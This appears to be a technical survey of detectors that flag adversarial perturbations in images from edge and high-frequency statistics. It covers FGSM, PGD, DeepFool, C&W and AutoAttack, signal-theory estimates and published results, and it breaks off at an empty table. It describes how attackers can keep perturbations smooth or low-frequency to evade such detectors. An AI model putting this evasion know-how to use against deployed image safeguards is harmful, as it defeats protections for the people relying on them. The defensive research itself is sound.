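# Detecting adversarial perturbations in images from edges and high-frequency content

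## Adversarial perturbations, edges, frequencies and how a detector is scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. The network is usually a classifier, which takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Some defences make the classifier harder to fool. Others leave it unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious images so that nobody acts on their labels. Many perturbations look like fine pixel noise, which tends to add edges and high-frequency content to an image, so some detectors measure one or the other.

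Most of these detectors are image-only, meaning they use the input image but nothing from the network under attack. A network-reading detector also uses the network's outputs or internal activations. An image counts as benign if no attacker has altered it, even if it has camera noise or compression artifacts.

### The size of a perturbation

An 8-bit image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), with three values per pixel if the image is in colour. The attack strength, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value, as a fraction of that range. At ε = 8/255 a value can change by up to 8 levels, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change every value in the image at once.

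*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances in common use. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so ε is a cap on L∞. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. In a 32 × 32 colour image with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, while switching just three values from 0 to 1 gives about 1.73. An edge filter would respond to those two changes very differently.

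The units of ε also need checking, because papers use different ones. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states ε in whole grey levels and keeps most of its experiments to 16 or below, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is a little under 8 grey levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph with an ε of 0.007. On a scale of 0 to 1 that would be nearly two grey levels, but it was one, because GoogLeNet converts pixel values to a different scale.

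Small perturbations can change a model's output because their effects add up across many inputs. This is easiest to see in a linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Suppose a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each value is equally likely to move up or down, the typical shift is only about 0.12. The perturbation is therefore harmful because of how it lines up with the network's weights, which an image-only detector cannot access. The detector can only look for traces of the perturbation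 in the pixels, and harmless noise may leave similar ones.

### The attacks

A handful of attacks recur in almost every test of a detector. The oldest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. From its gradient ∇ₓL, the attacker can determine whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM moves each value by the full ε in the direction that raises it.

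The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps. Each step recomputes the gradient, moves every pixel value by one grey level and clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Their rule for the number of steps gives 10 when ε is 8 grey levels. Because the direction can change from step to step, many values end up changing by less than ε, and the perturbation is finer than FGSM's.

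Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure but starts from a random point inside the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better, which helps explain why PGD became a default test.

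FGSM, BIM and PGD all work within a fixed ε. A minimal-distortion attack instead seeks the smallest change that alters the output. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest move to the nearest boundary between labels, makes that move and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. (For the comparison they gave FGSM the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images, so the gap doesn't come from an inflated ε.)

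The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually written C&W, is slower and more thorough. In its common L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f is a function that falls to zero once the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value that still works, so the attack spends as little as possible on distortion. In one extreme case on ImageNet it succeeded by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value, a single grey level. A detector that depends on added noise has very little to go on there.

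AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from published defences, and in all but two cases accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. They propose it as a minimum test for any new defence. By 2022, when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared, the public leaderboard RobustBench was using AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defended models.

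### Edges

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, and an edge map is an image that records where, and how sharply, it does so. The simplest way to make one is to subtract neighbouring pixels. Here is a small patch of grey levels, dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
50   50   52  200  201  200
51   50   50  199  200  200
50   52   51  201  200  199
```

Subtracting each value from the one to its right gives:

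```
 0    2  148    1   -1
-1    0  149    1    0
 2   -1  150   -1   -1
```

The boundary stands out in the third column and everything else is close to zero. Gradient energy reduces such a map to one number, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The horizontal differences contribute 66,620, of which 66,605 comes from the three that cross the boundary, and the vertical differences contribute 18. A picture's contents can easily add far more to this total than its noise does, so a threshold that suits a photograph of a clear sky may be useless for one of a hedge.

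The Sobel operator refines the subtraction. It works on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood and takes the right-hand column minus the left-hand one, with the middle row counted twice, which averages out some noise along the edge. It does the same vertically, bottom minus top, and combines the two results Gx and Gy into an edge strength:

G = √(Gx² + Gy²)

At the third pixel of the middle row above, Gx is 597 and Gy is 1, so G is about 597.

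The Laplacian measures how much a pixel differs from its four direct neighbours. It is the sum of the neighbours' values minus four times the centre value. At the same pixel it is 152, and one pixel to the right, across the boundary, it is −145, a change of sign that marks the edge.

John Canny's edge detector of 1986 adds several stages to produce clean, thin lines. It first blurs the image with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average of nearby pixels, to suppress noise. It then computes the strength and direction of the gradient, often with Sobel filters, and keeps only pixels with a stronger gradient than their neighbours across the edge, which thins thick edges to a line. Finally, it applies two thresholds to the remaining pixels. It keeps pixels above the high threshold, discards those below the low one, and keeps those in between only if they touch a strong one. The output is a black-and-white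 map of the edges.

Canny designed his edge detector to ignore noise, which is a drawback when it is used to find noise. The blur removes some of the trace that raw differences would show, but not all of it, and the amount removed depends on the filter width and the thresholds. In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) attacked brain scans with FGSM. Judging example images by eye, they found the noise almost impossible to see in the scans but easier to see in the Canny edge maps of those scans.

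### Spatial frequency

The other way to describe fine detail is by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness rises and falls across the image. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions, and the narrower the stripes, the higher the frequency. Low frequencies carry the rough shape of things, and high frequencies carry details such as edges (Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen, 2020, *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*).

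The discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each pattern an image contains. For one colour channel X of N × N pixels it is

F(l, k) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

with m and n each running from 0 to N − 1. The pair (l, k) picks out a pattern by the number of cycles it completes down and across the image. The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine wave together, and the sum measures how well the image matches them. Each F(l, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude, the square root of its squared real and imaginary parts added together, gives the strength of the pattern, and its phase gives the position of the stripes. The magnitudes for all frequencies together make up the magnitude spectrum.

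For a row of four pixels with values 10, 12, 10 and 12, the transform has magnitudes 44, 0, 4 and 0. The 44 is at frequency zero and equals the total brightness. The 4 is at frequency two, the fastest alternation possible in four pixels. A flat row of 11s would have the same 44 and zeros everywhere else, so the two rows differ only at the highest frequency. In longer rows, too, the highest frequency is half the number of pixels, and the magnitudes beyond it mirror those below.

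Harder and colleagues apply the transform to each colour channel separately, which yields 3,072 magnitudes for a 32 × 32 image. They justify this by arguing that a perturbation depends on the image and looks random pixel by pixel, but its effect on the spectrum is more systematic across images.

### Scoring a detector

Detecting a perturbation is a different task from classifying the perturbed image correctly. A detector decides whether someone has altered an image, and it can be right even when the classifier mislabels that image. A robust classifier gives the right label whether or not anyone notices the attack. It is usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it labels correctly, which RobustBench uses to rank models. The two tasks can also place opposite requirements on edges. Kansana and colleagues trained classifiers on edge maps, hoping that edges would stay relatively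 stable under attack, and found these classifiers more resistant to FGSM than ones trained on the original scans. An edge-based detector, however, needs the edges to change. Both approaches can work if the main outlines survive while faint new edges appear around them, but a good result on one task is not evidence of a good result on the other.

Studies also differ in which images they count. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack an adversarial image, whether or not the network misclassifies it. Harder and colleagues tested their detector only on images from successful attacks.

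Most detectors give each image a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate (also called recall, or true positive rate) is the share of attacked images flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of benign images flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Both apply only to the images and attacks tested, and an attacker who knows the detector can also design a perturbation to keep the score below the threshold.

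AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three attacked images score 9, 7 and 4, and three benign ones score 5, 3 and 2. The attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, the exception being the pair with scores 4 and 5, so the AUC is 89%. The weakness of AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, including those with false positive rates too high for practical use.

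F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are attacked:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and so F1 does too. Test sets often hold one attacked image for every benign one, as the set of Harder and colleagues does. Outside the laboratory attacks may be very rare. Take a detector with a 97% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, and give it 10,000 images:

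| | Half attacked | One attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images flagged | 4,850 | 0.97 on average |
| Benign images flagged | 250 | about 500 |
| Precision | 95% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 96% | 0.4% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When one image in 10,000 is attacked, it flags about 500 benign images for each attacked one, and people will probably stop checking its alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% without lowering the detection rate.

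## Signal theory: why small pixel noise shows up in edges and high frequencies

An image-only detector works only if a perturbation leaves a trace that stands out from the image's own detail. Signal theory gives an estimate of that trace's size, assuming the perturbation behaves like random noise. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, starts from the premise that FGSM and PGD produce nearly random patterns of plus and minus signs, which are small in total but have a lot of gradient energy for their size.

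### How much gradient energy noise adds

Let x be the image, δ the perturbation, and D the operation of subtracting neighbouring pixels, both horizontally and vertically. The gradient energy of the image is E(x) = Σ(Dx)². Because D(x + δ) = Dx + Dδ, the energy of the attacked image has three parts:

E(x + δ) = Σ(Dx)² + Σ(Dδ)² + 2Σ(Dx)(Dδ)

The first term is the energy of the original image, the second is the energy of the noise, and the third is a cross term that depends on how the noise lines up with the image.

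Suppose each value of δ is either +ε or −ε, with equal probability and independently of its neighbours. The difference between two neighbours is then zero half the time and ±2ε the other half, so its average square is ½ × 4ε² = 2ε². Away from the borders, each pixel has one horizontal and one vertical difference, so the noise adds 4ε² per pixel on average. The cross term averages to zero because plus and minus are equally likely at every pixel.

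Brightness in the table runs from 0 to 1. The last column is for an image with a gradient energy of 0.01 per pixel before the attack, so neighbouring pixels typically differ by about 18 grey levels.

| ε | Energy added per pixel | Increase for an image with energy 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.0157 | 157% |
| 8/255 | 0.0039 | 39% |
| 4/255 | 0.00098 | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0.00025 | 2.5% |
| 1/255 | 0.00006 | 0.6% |

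Halving ε cuts the gradient energy that the perturbation adds by a factor of four, but in a linear model it only halves the shift in the output. An attacker who can manage with a weaker perturbation therefore reduces the detector's signal much more than the attack's effect. Photographs differ in gradient energy by far more than 10%, so a threshold on total energy could plausibly catch many attacks at 16/255 but would probably catch few at 2/255.

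The relative increase also varies across the image, so noise is easy to find in a flat area such as a clear sky and very hard to find along a sharp outline. In the small patch of grey levels shown earlier, the three differences that cross the boundary contribute 66,605 to the gradient energy, and the other 24 contribute 33 in total. Noise of 8 grey levels adds 128 to each squared difference on average, or 3,072 over those 24. This multiplies the energy of the flat areas by more than 90, while the energy of the boundary rises by 0.6%.

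### Why the noise stands out at high frequencies

Frequency gives another view of the same effect. Take a wave that advances by an angle ω from one pixel to the next, so that ω = 0 is a flat row and ω = π is a row that alternates at every pixel. Subtracting neighbours multiplies the wave's power, which is its squared magnitude, by

|e^(iω) − 1|² = 4 sin²(ω/2)

This factor is about 0.04 for stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, 0.59 for every 8 pixels, 2 for every 4 and 4 for every 2. Independent noise has the same average power at every frequency, and 4 sin²(ω/2) averages 2 over the whole range, which again gives 2ε² per direction. About 82% of that energy comes from the upper half of the frequency range.

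The power of natural images falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, so a pattern with twice the frequency has about a quarter of the power. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the general law as 1/f^α, with α typically about 2. Since the power of the noise doesn't fall, the ratio of noise power to image power grows roughly as f². In a 32 × 32 image, the slowest pattern completes one cycle and the fastest completes 16, so the ratio is about 256 times higher at the highest frequency than at the lowest. In a 224 × 224 photograph, where the fastest pattern completes 112 cycles, the factor is about 12,500.

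The difference filter multiplies image and noise by the same amount at each frequency, so it leaves that ratio unchanged. It still helps because gradient energy is a sum over all frequencies. At low frequencies, 4 sin²(ω/2) is close to ω², which cancels the image's 1/f² falloff. After filtering, the image has roughly equal energy at each frequency instead of nearly all of it at low frequencies, and the noise has most of its energy at high frequencies. A frequency-based detector can go further and drop the low frequencies.

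By the same reasoning, a smooth perturbation should be almost invisible to an edge filter. Corbino used one as a control:

δ(i, j) = ε sin(4πi/H) sin(4πj/W)

This is a gentle wave with two cycles down and two across an image of height H and width W. Its largest change is essentially ε, the same as for the noise, but in a 227 × 227 image its own gradient energy is only about 0.0015ε² per pixel, roughly 2,600 times less than the 4ε² of independent noise. A factor of four comes from the wave being weaker than ε in most places, and the rest from its smoothness. When Corbino added the wave to a photograph, the detector's statistic barely changed. So attack strength alone doesn't determine how much of a trace a perturbation leaves.

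### Where the noise model breaks down

Attackers don't draw δ at random. They compute it from the network, and neighbouring values may well be related. If the values average zero, have mean square σ² and have a correlation ρ between neighbours, the energy they add per pixel is

4σ²(1 − ρ)

Independent ±ε noise has σ² = ε² and ρ = 0. In a checkerboard, every neighbour has the opposite sign, so ρ = −1. It adds 8ε², the most any perturbation of strength ε can add. A smooth pattern has ρ close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

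The choice of attack affects both quantities. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while PGD often changes many of them by less. If PGD's changes were evenly spread between −ε and +ε, σ² would be ε²/3 and the added energy would be a third of FGSM's. Corbino gives much the same explanation for why PGD raises gradient energy less than FGSM does.

The sign function, however, moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies, as Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. If a gradient varies as a smooth wave with a period of 16 pixels, a perturbation that followed the wave, with peaks of ε, would add about 0.08ε² per pixel to the squared differences between neighboring pixels along that direction. FGSM keeps only the sign, so its perturbation jumps by 2ε twice in every cycle and adds 0.5ε², over six times as much.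 FGSM can therefore produce a perturbation with sharp edges even when the network's gradients are smooth.

The cross term is harder to deal with. Apart from border effects, it equals

−2 Σ δ · L(x)

where L(x) is the Laplacian of the image. For random noise this sum is small. In a 224 × 224 image with a typical Laplacian of 0.1, it comes to less than 1% of the noise term at ε = 8/255.

A perturbation that follows the image's content can lower the image's gradient energy. Suppose an attacker moved every pixel by 4/255 towards the average of its neighbours, in an image where the Laplacian has an average size of 0.1. The cross term would be −0.0031 per pixel, more than enough to outweigh the noise term, which cannot exceed 0.0020. A perturbation also has to fool the network, so it is unlikely to line up with the image this well. At low attack strengths, though, even weak alignment can offset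 the noise term, because the noise term shrinks with ε² and the cross term only with ε. At 1/255 in the same image, a cross term at 8% of its maximum would cancel the noise term or double its effect, depending on the sign.

Saturated areas cause a smaller error. A pixel already at 255 can't get any brighter, so in a patch of pure white, half of the changes disappear and the noise adds only a quarter of the predicted energy.

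The strength an attack needs may also depend on the image. In *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, Liang and Pun (2026) build on earlier evidence that images with strong texture are harder to attack. Slightly sharpening images before attacking them at ε = 10/255 raised the average accuracy of 17 classifiers on the attacked images from 41.3% to 56.0%. The attacker computed the perturbations on a different network from those 17. If the same holds for minimal-distortion attacks, they would use the least noise on smooth images, where noise would be easiest to see.

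### Which frequencies real perturbations contain

Several groups have measured the spectra of real perturbations, and their results support the noise model only in some cases. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every image in a test set, kept the perturbations that changed the label, and averaged their magnitude spectra. Against a normally trained classifier, the perturbations had about the same strength at every frequency, as the noise model assumes. They contain a lot of high-frequency content compared with a natural image but are not concentrated at high frequencies.

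When Yin and colleagues attacked a classifier that had been adversarially trained (trained on attacked images), however, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum much like that of natural images. An edge or frequency detector would probably do much worse on them, since the f² advantage depends on the perturbation having a flatter spectrum than the image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports the same contrast in images generated from models. Those from standard models had a flat spectrum, while those from more robust models came closer to the 1/f² spectrum of real photographs but didn't reach it.

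In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) examined two of AutoAttack's attacks, a PGD variant and Square Attack, on the 32 × 32 colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Averaged over 1,000 images, the pixel changes showed no obvious pattern, but the accumulated magnitudes of the spectral changes did. This may be partly because positive and negative pixel changes cancel in an average, while magnitudes can't. But Lorenz and colleagues also describe the spectral changes as well localised, and independent noise would have spread them evenly.

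Perturbations aimed at targets other than classifiers provide some supporting evidence. *BlurGuard* (2025) examined perturbations that people add to their photographs to stop AI tools from editing them. The changes were too small to see and stayed within an L∞ limit, yet they often pushed the spectrum noticeably away from the 1/f² law. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) studied perturbations that inflate an automatic video-quality score. Their spectrum was at least 100 times weaker than the image's and was noticeably reduced at low frequencies. Both findings fit the idea that the trace is easiest to see at high frequencies, but they are limited evidence about attacks on classifiers.

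Maiya and colleagues dispute the common view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. They argue that it grew out of an assumption that changes invisible to people must be high-frequency, and out of early successes with blurring and JPEG compression as defences on CIFAR-10. Those defences worked much less well on larger datasets. To test the view, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to measure how strongly a classifier's output reacts to each frequency in the perturbation. They did this for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

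On CIFAR-10, normally trained classifiers were most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted their sensitivity towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, classifiers were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies before any adversarial training. The difference persisted with a different architecture, smaller images or an L2 attack, so it probably comes from the dataset.

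Two further experiments by Maiya and colleagues support this. In the first, they restricted an attack to one frequency at a time. High frequencies worked best against the normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, but not against the ImageNet ones. In the second, they trained classifiers on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers evidently relied much more on coarse structure, so an attacker gains more by disturbing it.

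These results show which frequencies matter to the classifier, but a detector depends on which frequencies change in the pixels, and the two can differ. The sign step adds sharp edges to a perturbation even when the gradient is smooth. The image's own spectrum also helps the detector. Even if a perturbation has ten times less power at 100 cycles per image than at 10, it is about ten times more prominent relative to the image at the higher frequency, because the image's power drops by a factor of about 100. The results of Maiya and colleagues are therefore compatible with frequency-based detection on ImageNet, although they are a good reason not to assume that a detector tuned on CIFAR-10 will transfer.

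Later work mostly agrees that no single frequency band matters most in every case. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequency components between attacked and original CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies harmed standard models most, while low and middle frequencies harmed adversarially trained models most. This matches what Maiya and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

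Attackers can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to either low or high frequencies when attacking vision-language models, which take in images along with text. The low-frequency version succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency version 82%, so avoiding high frequencies barely reduced the success rate. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changed the compressed representation inside an image generator, which then decoded it into a smooth perturbation. Nearly all of the perturbation's energy was close to zero frequency, while attacks that changed pixels directly kept broad high-frequency content.

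Yin and colleagues had predicted that an attacker who searched for low-frequency errors would find them easily, because the normally trained classifiers they tested made errors under added waves of every frequency except the very lowest. They also warned that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them, and they blamed this for many false claims about detection. The high-frequency trace seems to be a feature of the usual pixel-based attacks on normally trained networks, and an attacker can avoid it.

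### A test of separate frequency bands

To find out which part of the spectrum their detector relies on, Harder and colleagues split the 32 index positions of the Fourier transform of CIFAR-10 images into four bands and tried to detect attacks from one band at a time. The BIM attack had the strength they usually use, 0.03. The last column of the table, which is not from their work, gives the frequencies, in cycles per image, that each band contains if the transform follows their printed formula.

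| Index positions | AUC for BIM | AUC for DeepFool | Frequencies in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 53.8% | 50.3% | 0 to 7 |
| 8–16 | 98.0% | 60.9% | 8 to 15 |
| 16–24 | 98.5% | 62.6% | 9 to 16 |
| 24–32 | 59.0% | 50.7% | 1 to 8 |

They took the first band to be the lowest quarter of frequencies and the last to be the highest quarter. Only the middle bands worked, so they concluded that adversarial attacks are a mid-frequency issue, not a high-frequency one.

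That reading looks wrong, because the indices in the paper's formula run from 0 to 31, starting at zero frequency. The highest frequency is therefore at index 16, and because of the mirroring described earlier, index 31 has the same frequency as index 1. The two bands that failed would then both be low-frequency, and the two that worked would cover the upper half of the frequency range. The mirroring would also explain why the AUCs come in near-equal pairs for both attacks, which would be an odd coincidence if frequency rose steadily from the first band to the last.

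Software often moves zero frequency to the centre of a spectrum to make it easier to view, and Harder and colleagues describe the corners of their spectrum plots as the high-frequency areas, which is true only after such a move. If they also rearranged the values that went into the detector, the middle bands would contain the lowest frequencies and the result would point the opposite way. The paired AUCs fit this layout equally well. But the printed formula has no such rearrangement, and under the noise model the low-frequency bands should fail because the image is strongest there. BIM was most likely easiest to detect at high frequencies, but this is an inference from the formula. Repeating the test with bands defined by actual frequency would settle the question.

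The low frequencies seem to have added nothing useful. The AUC for BIM was 98.7% with the two middle bands together and 97.8% with the whole spectrum. DeepFool shows the same pattern across the bands, but its AUC was much lower, and no combination of bands raised it above 64.2%. DeepFool is a minimal-distortion attack, and choosing better frequencies did not make up for how little noise it leaves.

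## Tests of edge statistics computed from the image alone

A detector can also measure edges directly from the pixels, without a Fourier transform. Some detectors compare a single number with a threshold, while others train a classifier on thousands of measurements.

### Gradient energy as a single score

Corbino scores an image by dividing its gradient energy by the sum of its squared pixel values:

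T(x) = (gradient energy of x) / Σ x²

The division cancels the effect of overall brightness. Doubling every pixel value multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so T stays the same. The user can set the threshold with clean images alone, by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, say 1%, computing T for each image, and picking the value that 1% of them exceed.

Corbino computes the gradient energy by converting the image to greyscale and applying mimetic operators. These are difference filters that are as accurate at the border of the image as in the middle, so the border doesn't inflate the score. They come in four orders. The lowest essentially subtracts neighbouring pixels, and the higher ones combine more pixels to estimate the slope more accurately.

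Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers and one network, a small classifier called SqueezeNet. At ε = 16/255, FGSM changed the label from bell pepper to doormat and multiplied T by 4.1 to 5.0, depending on the order of the filter. PGD changed the label to maraca and multiplied T by 1.9 to 2.2. The smooth wave described earlier, with the same ε, changed T by at most 1%. Higher-order filters gave larger ratios because they respond more strongly to the highest frequencies. From the lowest order to the highest, the amount that FGSM added to T grew by about 50%, while the clean photograph's T grew by 15%.

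These ratios compare an attacked photograph with its own clean version, which a detector in use never has. The detector would have to compare T with a threshold set using other photographs, and Corbino didn't measure how much T varies between photographs. The test therefore gives no false positive rate, and a detection rate from one picture would mean little.

T could easily vary widely between unattacked photographs, because it corrects for brightness but not for content. At equal brightness, T grows with the square of the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. An unattacked photograph with differences twice as large as those in the peppers picture would score about as high as the peppers picture does after FGSM, and one with differences 40% larger would score about as high as it does after PGD.

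Weaker attacks should be much harder to separate. Only the first row of the table contains measurements. The other rows are calculated from Corbino's ratios, using the rule from signal theory that the added energy scales with ε².

| ε | FGSM, lowest order | FGSM, highest order | PGD, lowest order | PGD, highest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 (measured) | 4.09 | 5.05 | 1.94 | 2.23 |
| 8/255 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
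| 4/255 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 2/255 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

At ε = 4/255, FGSM would raise the lowest-order T by about as much as a 9% increase in the typical difference between neighbours would. The PGD estimates may be a little low, because more of PGD's changes could reach the limit when ε is smaller. All of the estimates ignore the cross term, which matters more as ε falls.

Converting the image to greyscale probably also loses some of the signal. With the usual weights for red, green and blue (0.30, 0.59 and 0.11), noise that is independent in each channel keeps only about 45% of the energy it would keep if it were identical in all three. Corbino proposes scoring each colour channel separately as an extension.

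### Edge strength and edge counts across many images

Tests on larger sets of images found smaller shifts. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked HED, a neural network that draws edge maps. They used iterative FGSM with ε at 16 grey levels on 200 photographs. In one version of the attack, they sought only to make HED's output wrong. In the others, they sought to make HED produce an inverted edge map, a map with no edges, or a map with edges everywhere.

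These perturbations can also fool ordinary classifiers. The version designed to produce edges everywhere cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 71.3% to 15.9%.

| | SSIM | Edge-SSIM | Mean size of Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 1.000 | 1.000 | 37.2 |
| Any wrong output | 0.760 | 0.342 | 45.4 |
| Inverted edge map | 0.684 | 0.281 | 47.9 |
| No edges | 0.754 | 0.318 | 50.6 |
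| Edges everywhere | 0.675 | 0.297 | 48.7 |

SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and structure. Edge-SSIM does the same for their Laplacian maps. Both separate attacked images from clean ones very clearly here, but both need the clean original. An unattacked image scores exactly 1, the score for identical images, only because it is compared with itself. A deployed detector has no original, so it could use only the Laplacian of these three measures.

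The mean size of the Laplacian rose by 22% to 36%, which Cosgrove and Yuille call a small effect. They report averages but not how much the photographs vary, so readers can't tell how many attacked images would stand out. They leave detection as an open question.

The rise is also smaller than the noise model predicts. With the four-neighbour Laplacian defined earlier, independent noise of ±16 grey levels would give an average of 64 on a blank image, well above anything in the table. The perturbations must have been weaker or smoother than that, unless Cosgrove and Yuille averaged the colour channels first, which would have cancelled part of the noise. The largest rise came from the attack designed to remove all edges, which lowered HED's edge probabilities but added the most fine detail to the pixels.

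Another of their experiments shows that edge statistics are only loosely related to how much a perturbation lowers accuracy. When they shuffled the pixels of the perturbation that had cut VGG16's accuracy to 15.9%, accuracy recovered to 65.1%. Shuffling destroys any smoothness between neighbouring pixels, so the shuffled version, though nearly harmless, would probably trigger an edge detector at least as easily as the original.

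Counting edges instead of measuring their strength gives similarly uneven results. Khormali and colleagues ran the Canny detector on images from five collections, before and after several attacks. They wanted to build an attack that doesn't change the edge count, but their baseline figures show how much the usual attacks change it.

| Images | Original | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 76.9 |
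| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 65.4 | 71.4 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.8 | 100.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 95.2 | 141.0 | 105.1 | 104.1 |
| Large photographs (Open Images) | 347.9 | 403.0 | 355.9 | 354.0 |

FGSM raised the average count by 48% on traffic signs, but PGD and C&W never raised it by more than about 10%, and on large photographs they raised it by only about 2%. Part of the gap is due to FGSM's larger perturbations. On traffic signs, their L2 distance was more than three times that of PGD's perturbations.

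On large photographs, PGD changed the count by an average of 23.5 per image in either direction, but the mean rose by only 8. The count must therefore have fallen on some images, and a detector that flags high counts would miss those.

The settings of the Canny detector probably explain much of this weakness. Khormali and colleagues blurred each image with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about seven. Noise of 8 grey levels would shrink to just over 1 before edge detection began. On MNIST, JSMA was the only one of the five standard attacks that raised the average count. It makes large changes to a few pixels, and these are more likely to survive the blur.

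### Methods from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis tries to detect such changes without the original. Detecting adversarial perturbations from the image alone is a very similar problem. Goodfellow and colleagues likened adversarial examples to "accidental steganography".

Steganalysis usually starts by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and subtracting the prediction. The residual contains little of the picture's broad content and most of its fine noise, so the subtraction acts as a high-pass filter.

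*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) tries one of the simplest of these tests. A filter predicts each pixel's value as half the sum of its four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal neighbours. The prediction is exact wherever brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. The detector averages the differences between actual and predicted values over the image, giving less weight to areas where brightness varies a lot. It flags an image if this average exceeds the highest value found in the 50,000 clean training images of MNIST.

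Schöttle and colleagues tested it against PGD attacks on the 10,000 MNIST test images. They attacked both a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

| ε (pixel scale 0 to 1) | In grey levels | Detection rate, normal network | Detection rate, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
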